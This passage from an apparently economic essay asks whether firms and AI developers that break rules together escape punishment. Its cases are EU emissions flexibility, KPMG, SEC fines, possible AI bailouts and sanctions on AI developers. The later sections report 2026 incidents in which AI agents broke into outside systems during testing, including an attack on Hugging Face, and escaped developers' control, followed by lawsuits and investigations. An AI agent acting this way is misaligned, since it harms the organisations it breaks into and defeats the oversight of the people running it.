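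After talks between the Commission and the industry, the EU changed how it judges compliance for 2025 to 2027, with effect from 9 July 2025. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Additional flexibility as regards the calculation of manufacturers' compliance*, the Commission will charge a manufacturer only if its average over the three years exceeds its target for that period. A manufacturer that is five grams over its target in 2025 can now pay nothing if it meets its target in 2026 and is five grams under in 2027, assuming it sells about the same number of cars each year.

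The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, said the change would give manufacturers "the flexibility required to meet their emissions targets for 2025", according to the press release reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *CO2 emissions in cars*. This suggests that an industry-wide shortfall prompted the change. The reason was not a shortage of staff, because the Commission already calculates every manufacturer's emissions each year.

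Lawmakers may have feared that large penalties on many manufacturers at once would damage jobs and investment, or decided that the timetable was unreasonable. The amendment's wording fits either explanation. Its stated aim, in the text published by EU Monitor, is to give more flexibility from 2025 to 2027 while preserving the required reductions in emissions. The case is therefore weaker evidence for collective immunity than it first appears. The EU might also have made the same change for a single very large manufacturer.

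The manufacturers did not escape entirely either, because they still owe the penalty if they fail to make up the shortfall by the end of 2027. And the EU acted before the 2025 results were final, so manufacturers could respond by cutting emissions more slowly. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, expected new cars to emit about 5.6 grams more carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2025 than under the old rule, and 2.6 grams more in 2026 (ICCT, 2025). It estimated that the cars sold from 2025 to 2029 would emit an extra 26 to 51 megatons over their lifetimes. If that is right, at least some manufacturers could have cut emissions further in 2025 but no longer had to.

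There is little sign that the manufacturers planned this together. According to ICCT's figures, the industry did better than required between 2021 and 2024, before the stricter target applied. But the change also reduced the reward for meeting the target when competitors miss it. Manufacturers can form pools, which the Commission judges by their combined average, so one with very clean cars can charge a competitor to join it. A competitor with two more years to catch up has less reason to pay.

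### Sparing KPMG after Arthur Andersen

In 2005, the accounting firm KPMG admitted to a fraud that had created at least $11 billion in false tax losses for wealthy clients. According to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), the clients had evaded at least $2.5 billion in taxes. American prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy but deferred the prosecution, agreeing to drop the charge at the end of 2006 if the firm met their conditions.

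Three years earlier, prosecutors had indicted another large accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, for obstruction of justice, and it had collapsed. Weil (2005) wrote in the Wall Street Journal report *KPMG to Pay $456 Million In Settlement on Tax Shelters* that an indictment would almost certainly have destroyed KPMG too. If convicted, KPMG could no longer have worked for public companies, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG Agrees to $456M Shelter Settlement*. It was then auditing hundreds of them, according to *Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG*, from the PCAOB, the American regulator of auditors.

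The government openly gave the wider damage as a reason for its decision. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* (2005), Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. He did not mention how few large accounting firms remained, but Andersen's collapse had reduced the number from five to four, so KPMG's clients would have had fewer alternatives than Andersen's did. Other firms had enough capacity to take on Andersen's work, but they might not have had enough to take on KPMG's as well.

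That resembles the table of scanner companies, except that the closures would have come three years apart. It doesn't resemble herding, because KPMG sold its tax shelters from 1996, long before it could have known that Andersen would collapse, and the two firms committed different offences. KPMG was protected by its own importance in a market with few competitors, so it was more like a bank that is too big to fail than one of a group that is too many to fail.

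KPMG was protected from closure but was still punished. It paid $456 million, more than three times the $128 million in fees it had earned from the four shelters. It also had to close two of its tax practices, one of which advised wealthy individuals, and accept an independent monitor for three years. Prosecutors charged nine people, including the firm's former deputy chairman and two former heads of its tax practice. They dropped the case against the firm in January 2007, when 18 people still faced charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

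### Fines for more than 100 financial firms

American financial firms have to keep records of their employees' business messages, but many employees used WhatsApp and similar services that their firms did not record. The large number of firms breaking the rule did not protect them from punishment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American securities regulator, charged more than 100 firms between December 2021 and November 2024 and imposed over $2 billion in penalties (SEC, 2024). It described the problem as "widespread noncompliance" and treated this as a reason to pursue the whole industry.

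Staff shortages did not protect these firms either. The SEC brought cases against more than 70 of them in the 2024 fiscal year alone. Similar offences are probably quicker to deal with, because much of the legal argument and many of the settlement terms can be reused, so copying each other's offence can make firms easier to punish. In the example with 100 firms, suppose that each case after the first took only a third of the work. The authority could then handle 28 cases instead of ten, and an offender would face an expected penalty of 1.4 even if all 100 firms offended. Complying would therefore be the better choice whatever the others did.

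The settlements imposed more than small fines. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) reports that nearly all the firms had to admit what they had done, which is rare in SEC settlements, and most had to hire independent compliance consultants for several years. The SEC also rewarded firms for cooperating. Shaw's *WhatsApp case raises question if firms can even comply with SEC rules* reports that in September 2024 the SEC fined 12 firms a total of $88 million but only censured one that it credited with helping its investigation.

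By then, two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, were objecting to the penalties. According to the law firm Proskauer, they argued that the problem affected the whole industry and that the SEC should reconsider its approach. Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* quotes them as doubting that firms had "an achievable path to compliance". They were arguing that the rule was unreasonable, with the number of offenders as part of the evidence, rather than that punishing so many firms would damage the economy.

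The objectors' view later prevailed. In April 2026, the SEC's new leadership criticised the 95 record-keeping actions that its predecessors had brought since the 2022 fiscal year, and the $2.3 billion in penalties that resulted (SEC, 2026). It said these cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had been a poor use of the agency's resources. Firms that break the same rule now may well be less likely to be punished. But this protection came too late for the firms that had already paid. It also came from a change of opinion about the rule, which could help even a firm that broke it alone.

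### Why a fine changes the problem

A fine leaves a firm open, so its customers don't need to find a replacement. Fining 100 firms may do roughly 100 times as much harm as fining one, but the harm doesn't jump suddenly, as it would if the last competitor closed. A fine also brings in money for the state, whereas a bank rescue costs the state money.

A large number of offenders therefore gives an authority much less reason to spare them if it can use fines. Such an authority also avoids the bank regulator's problem of time inconsistency. Fines do not solve a shortage of inspectors, since someone still has to find the offenders and prove what they did.

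Fines also have a limit. Suppose an offence earns a firm 8 and the authority catches one offender in four. A fine must exceed 32 to make the offence unprofitable. If the firm's assets are 20, a fine that large would close it. If many such firms had committed the offence, the authority would again have to consider who could replace them all. It could keep the fines below 20, but then the offence would still be profitable.

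A modest penalty can also close a firm if it leads to the loss of a licence. KPMG could afford $456 million, but a conviction would have barred it from its main business. Charging the individuals responsible avoids both problems, because a firm can stay open while its former executives stand trial. This works only where prosecutors can show who made the decision, which is harder when thousands of employees have each sent a few unrecorded messages.

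## Would governments rescue AI companies that failed together?

AI companies could get into trouble together without breaking any rules, because they are making much the same bet, that customers will pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the data centres that run it, and many have invested in each other. If the bet fails, a government would probably have less reason to save them than to save banks, because a data centre can keep running under a new owner. It might be more willing to save the insurers, funds and banks that lent to them.

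### The size of the bet

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the technology companies that operate the largest data centres. Nine of them plan to invest $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030, according to an OECD summary reprinted by EACCNY, a business chamber in New York. All American companies outside finance together invested about three-quarters of that amount in 2025 alone.

The hyperscalers used to pay for most of this out of profits, but they now borrow heavily. They issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 stability report, as cited in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

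Another source of money is private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds and other nonbanks negotiate directly with borrowers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial regulators. Its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) cites a private-sector projection that AI infrastructure will cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with $800 billion of it coming from private credit. By the FSB's own narrow definition, the whole private credit market was worth only $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. The FSB also cites an OECD figure that AI-related companies accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, twice their average share over the previous five years. Even so, the average fund has fairly little at stake in AI.

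Debt is only part of what the companies have promised to pay. In the second quarter of 2026, seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. They also had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments, and nearly $1 trillion in signed leases that had not yet begun. The figures come from the US Federal Reserve, as reported in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*.

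### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a young AI company, which spends the 10 on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker now has 10 in sales and a stake in a growing customer. If the customer fails, the chip maker simultaneously loses the value of its stake and the orders it expected from that customer.

The IMF reviewed 14 of these circular deals made since 2023. They provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue, according to the IMF's summary, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). The financially weaker firms that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, and Stan adds that a handful of firms hold most of the financing and the revenue promises.

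The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value just when the revenue tied to them is in doubt. Guarantees can carry the same risk. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint gives the example of the chip maker Nvidia, which would have to pay out on its guarantees of future chip values when falling chip prices were already sharply reducing its profits.

Shareholdings also link the companies. Sharma (2026) reports in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake valued at $135 billion. Amazon's stake in the AI developer Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon had not sold the shares, so a crash could reverse the gain.

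These links could make a large AI developer too connected to fail. If it collapsed through its own mistakes, a rescue would protect its suppliers and shareholders. The companies could be too many to fail only if customers turned out not to want AI at the prices every developer needs to charge. Saving one developer would then do little for its suppliers, which would be in trouble anyway.

### What a new owner could do with a data centre

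In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the regulator rescues banks that fail together because outsiders would run them badly. A data centre is easier to hand over. Suppose one cost 100 to build, of which the owner borrowed 90 at 10% interest. It earns 12 a year from customers and costs 5 a year to run. The remaining 7 doesn't cover the interest of 9, so the owner defaults. But the data centre is still worth running, because it brings in 7 a year more than it costs to run, and a buyer who paid 50 for it would make 14% a year. The old owner loses the 10 it invested and the lenders lose 40, but service to customers may continue without interruption.

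In the model, Δ measures how much worse outsiders would run a data centre than its old owner did. If the new owner runs it equally well, Δ is zero, and the regulator prefers to sell no matter how many data centres are in default. A very low price would hurt the lenders, but it would mostly move money from them to the buyers.

Failed banks in the model also have good prospects, because their second round of loans is as likely to succeed as any other bank's. AI companies that fail because they built too much may not. The FSB lists overcapacity among the possible causes of losses on data centres. If some data centres have too few customers to cover even their running costs, closing them wastes nothing, and a bailout would spend public money to keep them open.

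Developers are harder to replace than buildings. A buyer can run a trained model's files on its own machines, but the researchers who would have built the next model can leave. A developer that spends more on research than it earns also needs new funding every year, whoever owns it. If the research stopped, the country might lose research capacity that selling the chips would not preserve, and a government worried about foreign competitors might pay to prevent that.

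A hyperscaler could probably afford to take over one failed developer. After a general crash, though, hyperscalers would have lost revenue and paper profits on the same circular deals, and Stan reports that their free cash flow is already falling fast. They would be less able to buy when more companies needed a buyer, as happens with banks. But the largest hyperscalers also sell advertising, software or ordinary cloud storage, so they are less likely to fail with the developers than ten banks that have all lent to the same farmers are to fail together.

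AI data centres lose value quickly, so delay could be expensive. A government might therefore lend a bankrupt company enough to keep operating until it found a buyer. Such a loan would be much less generous to the owners than a bailout, and would give them no reason to want to fail.

### Would the lenders need rescuing?

Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the report *After the AI Crash* to prepare lawmakers for a collapse he considers plausible. In an interview with Hendrix for *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), he pointed out that a bank run threatens ordinary people's savings, and that there can be no such run on OpenAI or Anthropic. The usual reason for rescuing a bank therefore doesn't apply to them.

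A commentary in Social Europe similarly argues that AI shares could fall sharply without causing a financial crisis. People would spend less and some investment funds would lose money, but there is little evidence that banks or insurers have much money in AI shares. Its greater concern is loans. Pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most private credit, and banks lend to private credit funds. If enough data centres defaulted, insurers might need help, and the commentary raises the possibility of a federal bailout like that of the insurer American International Group in 2008.

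The Bloomberg column argues that a repeat of 2008 is unlikely, partly because most lenders to the AI boom have committed their money for a long time, so they can't demand it back in a panic and force borrowers to sell everything at once. The FSB likewise found that most private credit funds lock in their investors' money. However, more funds now allow withdrawals, and in early 2026 several received withdrawal requests above their limits. Some investors in AI shares have also borrowed on terms that can force a sale. The hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell holdings in July 2026 after losses on its AI bets led to demands for more collateral, according to Realtid's *IMF*.

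The largest American bank holding companies also have close to $1 trillion in exposure to big technology firms, data centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in Mint. Much of that is presumably safe, because utilities and profitable technology firms would keep paying.

The IMF tested how banks would cope with a downturn set off by an AI slowdown and weak bond markets. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that banks' capital held up well overall, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended the test with weak capital, up from 18% a year earlier. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that equity had paid for most of the boom, so a correction need not spread to the financial system. The IMF has become more concerned since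 then, as borrowing has grown.

A rescue of lenders could encourage AI companies to take more risk even if their owners expected to lose everything in a crash. An insurer that lends to an AI company can charge less interest if it expects to be rescued, and the company benefits from the lower rate for as long as it stays open. Banks gained in the same way from cheap deposits in Penati and Protopapadakis's model.

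A central bank might also respond to a crash by cutting interest rates, which would help every borrower, as in Farhi and Tirole's model. AI companies with long-term, fixed-rate loans would benefit less than the banks in that model, which relied on short-term debt. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high government debt and renewed inflation leave policymakers much less able to support the economy than in the past.

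### Who expects a rescue, and who opposes one?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a government backstop and then withdrew it. Ramzanali recalls a big backlash to her mention of loan guarantees. He thinks voters would hate to see the government write a cheque to a technology company, but he worries about a "slow bailout". States already give up billions of dollars in tax breaks for data centres, and the government could sign long-term contracts that overpay for AI services.

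A tax break of this kind gives companies a reason to build more data centres but not to fail together, because it is worth the same to a company whether its competitors are thriving or failing.

Sharma argues that if the American government took stakes in leading AI companies, as has recently been discussed, it would weaken market discipline and inflate the bubble further. If the government bought shares cheaply in a crisis, it would dilute the existing owners' stakes and make a rescue less attractive to them. Buying in good times would instead expose the government to the owners' losses in a crash, giving it another reason to prevent one.

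Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked in September 2026 whether the country was moving towards "a too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem" (quoted in CNA's *Fed's Schmid*). *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had raised the same question by early August. The Greek news site Reporter.gr notes that he did not claim this had already happened. He was asking about a network of firms and contracts rather than one giant company.

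In October 2026, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, led progressive Democrats in the House of Representatives in drafting a resolution against AI bailouts. The draft says that Congress must refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions that face collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and calls for supporting the Americans harmed instead. The resolution would not be binding, and its sponsors had not yet introduced it when Common Dreams reported on it in *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*.

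The resolution covers both data centre owners and insurers. Even if it were a binding law, its promise would be easiest to believe for data centre owners, because others can run their buildings, and hardest to believe for insurers that owe pensions to millions of people. Members of Congress who voted for the resolution would at least find a later rescue more embarrassing.

### Racing each other or hoping for a rescue?

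Companies might make the same bet because they are racing each other. The Bloomberg column in Mint predicts no more than two or three winners, and says this leads companies to invest too much.

Suppose building data centres costs a company 10. There is a 50% chance that AI pays off, in which case the companies that built share 50 equally. Otherwise they lose their money. A company that doesn't build gets nothing either way. The table shows each builder's expected gain, first without a rescue and then with one that gives each failed builder 4 of its 10 back.

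| Companies that build | Expected gain without a rescue | Expected gain with a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 17 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −3.75 | −1.75 |

Two companies race to build even if they are certain that no rescue will come, and half the time they fail together. The hope of a rescue draws in a third company that would otherwise have stayed out. So even if the race explains why companies began to make similar investments, expecting a rescue could still make the failure larger.

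Sharma describes some direct evidence of the fear of losing, in internal Microsoft emails that became public in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough, but Microsoft invested in OpenAI anyway. Scott's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud service and then share some big innovation with Microsoft's competitor. The emails concern OpenAI's early work, so they don't show why companies are spending trillions now.

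Loan prices could be a better test, as they were in Gong and Wagner's study of banks. If lenders expect a rescue only when many AI companies fail, they should undercharge for the risk of an industry-wide slump but not for the risk that one company's product fails. The discount should also grow when officials hint at support and shrink when they rule it out. Fear of losing a race would explain why companies borrow so much, but not why lenders would underprice only the risk of an industry-wide slump.

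## Could AI developers escape sanction by behaving alike?

Behaving alike would do little to protect AI developers from fines or damages, because a company can pay either and keep serving its customers. It might offer more protection against an order that takes their models out of use. Customers of one suspended developer could move to a competitor, but they would have no equally good alternative if a regulator suspended every leading developer at once.

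The EU can impose both kinds of sanction on developers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can restrict these models' access to the European market and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would owe at most €1.5 billion, and its models could stay on sale.

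### Who would serve the customers?

Suppose five leading developers each handle 18 of every 100 tasks that a country gives to AI, and smaller developers handle the other 10. A third of the leading developers' work is too hard for anyone else's models.

| Leading developers suspended | Tasks that must move | Leading developers left | Tasks that nobody can do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
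| 4 | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 0 | 30 |

When the regulator suspends one developer, the owners of the chips it used can rent them to the other four. If it suspends all five, no leading models are left to run on those chips. Smaller developers could do 60 of the 90 tasks, perhaps with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, but the other 30 would go undone.

Suspending all five therefore does far more harm than the sum of suspending each one alone. But in this example the harm appears only with the fifth suspension, whereas banning even two of the scanner companies left hospitals without maintenance. The regulator could suspend four of the five developers, as long as the fifth could get the chips, or suspend all five in turn for a month each. Suspending them in turn would work as a punishment, but not if the models were too dangerous to leave running.

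In practice, moving customers would be slower and more expensive. More than 1,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $1 million each over the past year, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. A bank that has built its software around one model has to test another before relying on it, and some models need adapting before they can run on different chips. If only one developer remained, it could also charge very high prices. These problems would probably make a regulator hesitate well before the fifth suspension.

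A regulator would have less reason to hesitate if it suspended only each developer's newest model, because customers could go back to an older one. If the offence happened during testing, the regulator could order all the developers at once to stop or change their tests without taking anything away from customers.

Developers might even mind a joint halt to testing less than a halt imposed on only one of them, because no competitor would get ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that the whole industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The government might be more reluctant. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the Trump administration has justified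 its largely hands-off approach by the need to win a race with China. The race would be a reason to spare all the developers, but also to spare a single developer well ahead of the others.

### Could developers count on being spared?

The Commission could threaten to suspend every leading developer if they all broke the same rule, but developers might not believe the threat. The law allows but does not require the Commission to restrict a model, and after a joint offence it would be under great pressure not to do so. A threat to fine them all would be much easier to believe.

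A developer would also need every other authority to hold back. American federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all act without the Commission's agreement. An attorney general who wins damages for one state's residents needn't give much weight to the effect on the national economy, like the separate bank regulators that Wagner and Zeng studied.

Developers could deliberately break the rules together only if they knew what their competitors were doing. They can see when competitors release models and what safety policies they publish, but they can't easily see how securely competitors run their tests. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers have often disclosed escapes by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) only weeks or months later. In some cases they did so only after independent researchers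 had found the escapes.

Developers may not know about their own failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A developer can't deliberately copy a security failure that neither it nor its competitor has noticed.

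Even when developers can see each other's conduct, each has to weigh the safety of offending together against what it would gain by being the only one to obey. Suppose two developers would each save 1 by skipping a safety measure. A suspended developer loses 30, and its competitor gains 20 from customers who switch. The regulator suspends a lone offender with probability q, but spares both if both offend.

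- If the competitor obeys, a developer expects 1 − 30q from offending, so offending pays if q is below 3.3%.
- If the competitor offends, a developer gets 1 from offending too and expects 20q from obeying, so offending pays if q is below 5%.

If q is above 5%, each developer obeys regardless of what the other does. If q is below 3.3%, each offends regardless, and would do so even if joint offenders got no special protection. That protection makes a difference only when q is between 3.3% and 5%, where a developer gains from offending if the other offends too but not otherwise.

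In general, if skipping the measure saves a developer s, and suspension would cost it L and earn its competitor G, that range runs from s/L to s/G. It exists only if L is greater than G. A suspended developer might well lose more than its competitor gains, for example because some customers stop using AI altogether. But the more easily customers can switch, the closer G is likely to be to L and the narrower the range.

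### What followed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers found that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The best known case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found that its models had accessed three organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind in a speech in October.

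Several authorities began to investigate after they learned how common the problem was. If behaving alike protected developers, the authorities should have held back.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands.

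The FTC had taken early steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the number of later disclosures can't have started it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should answer for the harm their products do, and that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to. As of early November, Infobae reported no formal action against either company.

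On 16 November, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, but the suit names only OpenAI.

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer had found. It said this only after California had sued, so we don't yet know whether a court will give the argument any weight. The suit asks for safer testing and money, neither of which would require OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, so Bonta doesn't have to consider who would serve OpenAI's customers.

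The next day, Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, alleging it had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children. Eight other states had sued the company in October over harm to teenagers. OpenAI told Oregon it was committed to policies for "the entire AI industry and not just one company", according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Arizona has also opened a criminal investigation into whether AI agents broke into banks. It covers OpenAI and other companies that the state has not named, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*.

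**The European Union.** The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to the Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it asked them how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said such requests always come first and that the Commission could still open investigations.

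No sanction by the FTC or the Commission over these incidents had been publicly reported by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that developers are protected, because large cases usually take much longer than a few months. The Commission has enforced another law, the Digital Services Act, against large online platforms since April 2023. By December 2026 it had reached preliminary findings against companies in 20 cases but had fined only three firms a total of €870 million, according to figures in inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

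A shortage of staff may also slow the Commission. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Similar incidents at five developers could overload them. But later cases may go faster than the first, as the SEC's WhatsApp cases probably did.

The developers may also avoid sanction because the law doesn't cover what they did. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a developer with such an incident would avoid punishment under the Act whether or not other developers had one too.

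### The EU's delay for high-risk systems

The EU has given companies more time to meet other parts of the AI Act. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Part of the reason was that regulators weren't ready. In September 2025, Virkkunen still opposed a delay but stressed that technical standards and national authorities had to be in place, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. When the Commission proposed the delay two months later, it cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Without finished standards, companies would have struggled to show that they complied.

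Widespread unreadiness did play a part in the delay, but this is not a clear case of collective immunity, because the postponed duties had not started to apply and no company had yet broken them. The missing standards would also have been a good reason to spare a single company that wasn't ready. Companies may still learn from the delay that a deadline can move if few of them are ready. That would reduce the reward for preparing early, as happened when the EU eased its emissions targets for car makers.

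The few leading developers didn't get the same relief from the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce those rules began on schedule in August 2026, although these companies dominate the market and would all have benefited from a delay.

### Why authors didn't spare Anthropic

Developers have already paid for one common practice, the use of pirated books. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries, and others accused Meta and OpenAI of using pirated books too. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

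Three months later, Anthropic agreed to a settlement reported at $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct, so authors can still sue over later conduct. It did not require Anthropic to withdraw any models.

The amount at stake depended on how many books Anthropic had copied, not on how many other companies had done the same. American law lets courts award $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For 500,000 books, that comes to between $375 million and $75 billion. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle, even though the judge had accepted its main argument about training.

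A regulator may spare an industry because it cares about the customers whom sanctions would hurt. But an author who drops a claim against a developer gives up the money it might bring, while most of the benefit goes to the company's investors and customers. If other developers have done the same, the author has more companies to sue. For example, The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Both companies deny its claims.

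Plaintiffs do have one reason to hold back. A bankrupt company can't pay them, so they will usually prefer a sum the defendant can afford. This may save a developer from ruin, though not from paying, and it applies just as much to a developer that offended alone.

Wider harm could still matter if plaintiffs asked a court to take models out of use. American courts consider the public interest before they grant such an order, so a judge might refuse to remove every leading model at once and award money instead. Congress could also change the law to protect the whole industry. Developers that broke the law together would be more likely to persuade Congress than one that did so alone, but they couldn't be sure of that when they downloaded the books.

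### Did developers copy each other to be spared?

Even if behaving alike did protect developers from sanction, that might not be why they did it. A developer might cut short its safety tests because a competitor is about to release a better model. Developers also use similar training methods, test their models in similar ways and hire researchers from each other, so they may make the same mistakes without copying each other.

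| Explanation | What else should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Developers want to be spared together | They copy more when leniency seems to depend on the number of offenders, and less after an authority shows it will punish them all |
| Developers are trying to keep up with competitors | They cut the same corners just before or after a competitor's release, even where no authority could punish them |
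| Developers share technical methods | The same failures appear at organisations that neither compete with the developers nor hope to be spared with them |

Virkkunen's list of organisations with incidents offers some evidence for shared methods. It included independent groups that evaluate models, Punto Informatico reports. These groups don't sell competing models, so a race for customers is a poor explanation for their failures. But they test the developers' models and may have inherited the same weaknesses from them.

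California's complaint supports the explanation that competition led OpenAI to take the risk. Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested this claim yet, but if it is true, OpenAI had a reason to take the risk whether or not other developers did.

The timing is also evidence against a joint plan to escape European penalties. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, before the EU could fine anyone for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. Developers could already face lawsuits in the United States, so the timing doesn't rule out a hope of being spared there.

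Internal documents would be the most direct evidence. If executives had written that nobody could punish the whole industry, that would support the first explanation, while messages about release dates would support the second. The FTC has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for records about safety incidents and safeguards, and California's lawsuit may reveal more. But executives may be careful about what they write down, so the absence of such statements would prove little.

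A change in enforcement that affected only some developers would be a better test. Suppose one country promised to fine every developer that tested its models carelessly, however many did so, while a similar country continued to decide case by case. If developers had been expecting to escape fines as long as many of them were careless, those in the first country should become more careful and less alike. To rule out an ordinary fear of fines as the cause, researchers would need to check that a lone offender had been equally likely to be fined in both countries before the promise.

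### Shared offences can lead to stricter rules

If every developer has an incident, people are more likely to blame the technology than a single company, and governments may respond with rules that apply to all developers. American legislators are considering a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A federal task force that Ferguson helps lead has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Axios, as cited by Infobae.

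The EU has also imposed stricter rules on a whole class of products. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The 7% cap is more than twice the maximum percentage for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The number of services offering such images did not prevent the ban.

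Stricter rules are less certain in the United States. In September, several leading developers signed an agreement at the White House to control major risks, but it is voluntary. President Trump has said he would "only encourage AI", although he added that the Department of Justice could step in if necessary.

The prospect of stricter rules may not stop a developer from offending, because the rules would also burden its competitors. Suppose a new rule would cost each of five developers 5. Skipping a safety measure saves a developer 1 but makes the rule 10 percentage points more likely. The developer therefore expects to lose 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while the other four expect to lose 2 between them. If all five skip the measure, each saves 1 but expects to lose 2.5, for a net loss of 1.5.

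All five would be better off if they all obeyed, but each has a reason to offend. Careful developers may therefore want authorities to act quickly against the first offender, before the whole industry suffers the consequences. By contrast, a developer already in trouble would prefer a rule that also binds its competitors to a lawsuit that costs it billions while they carry on as before.

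## Do users of the same AI model, or AI agents themselves, gain such protection?

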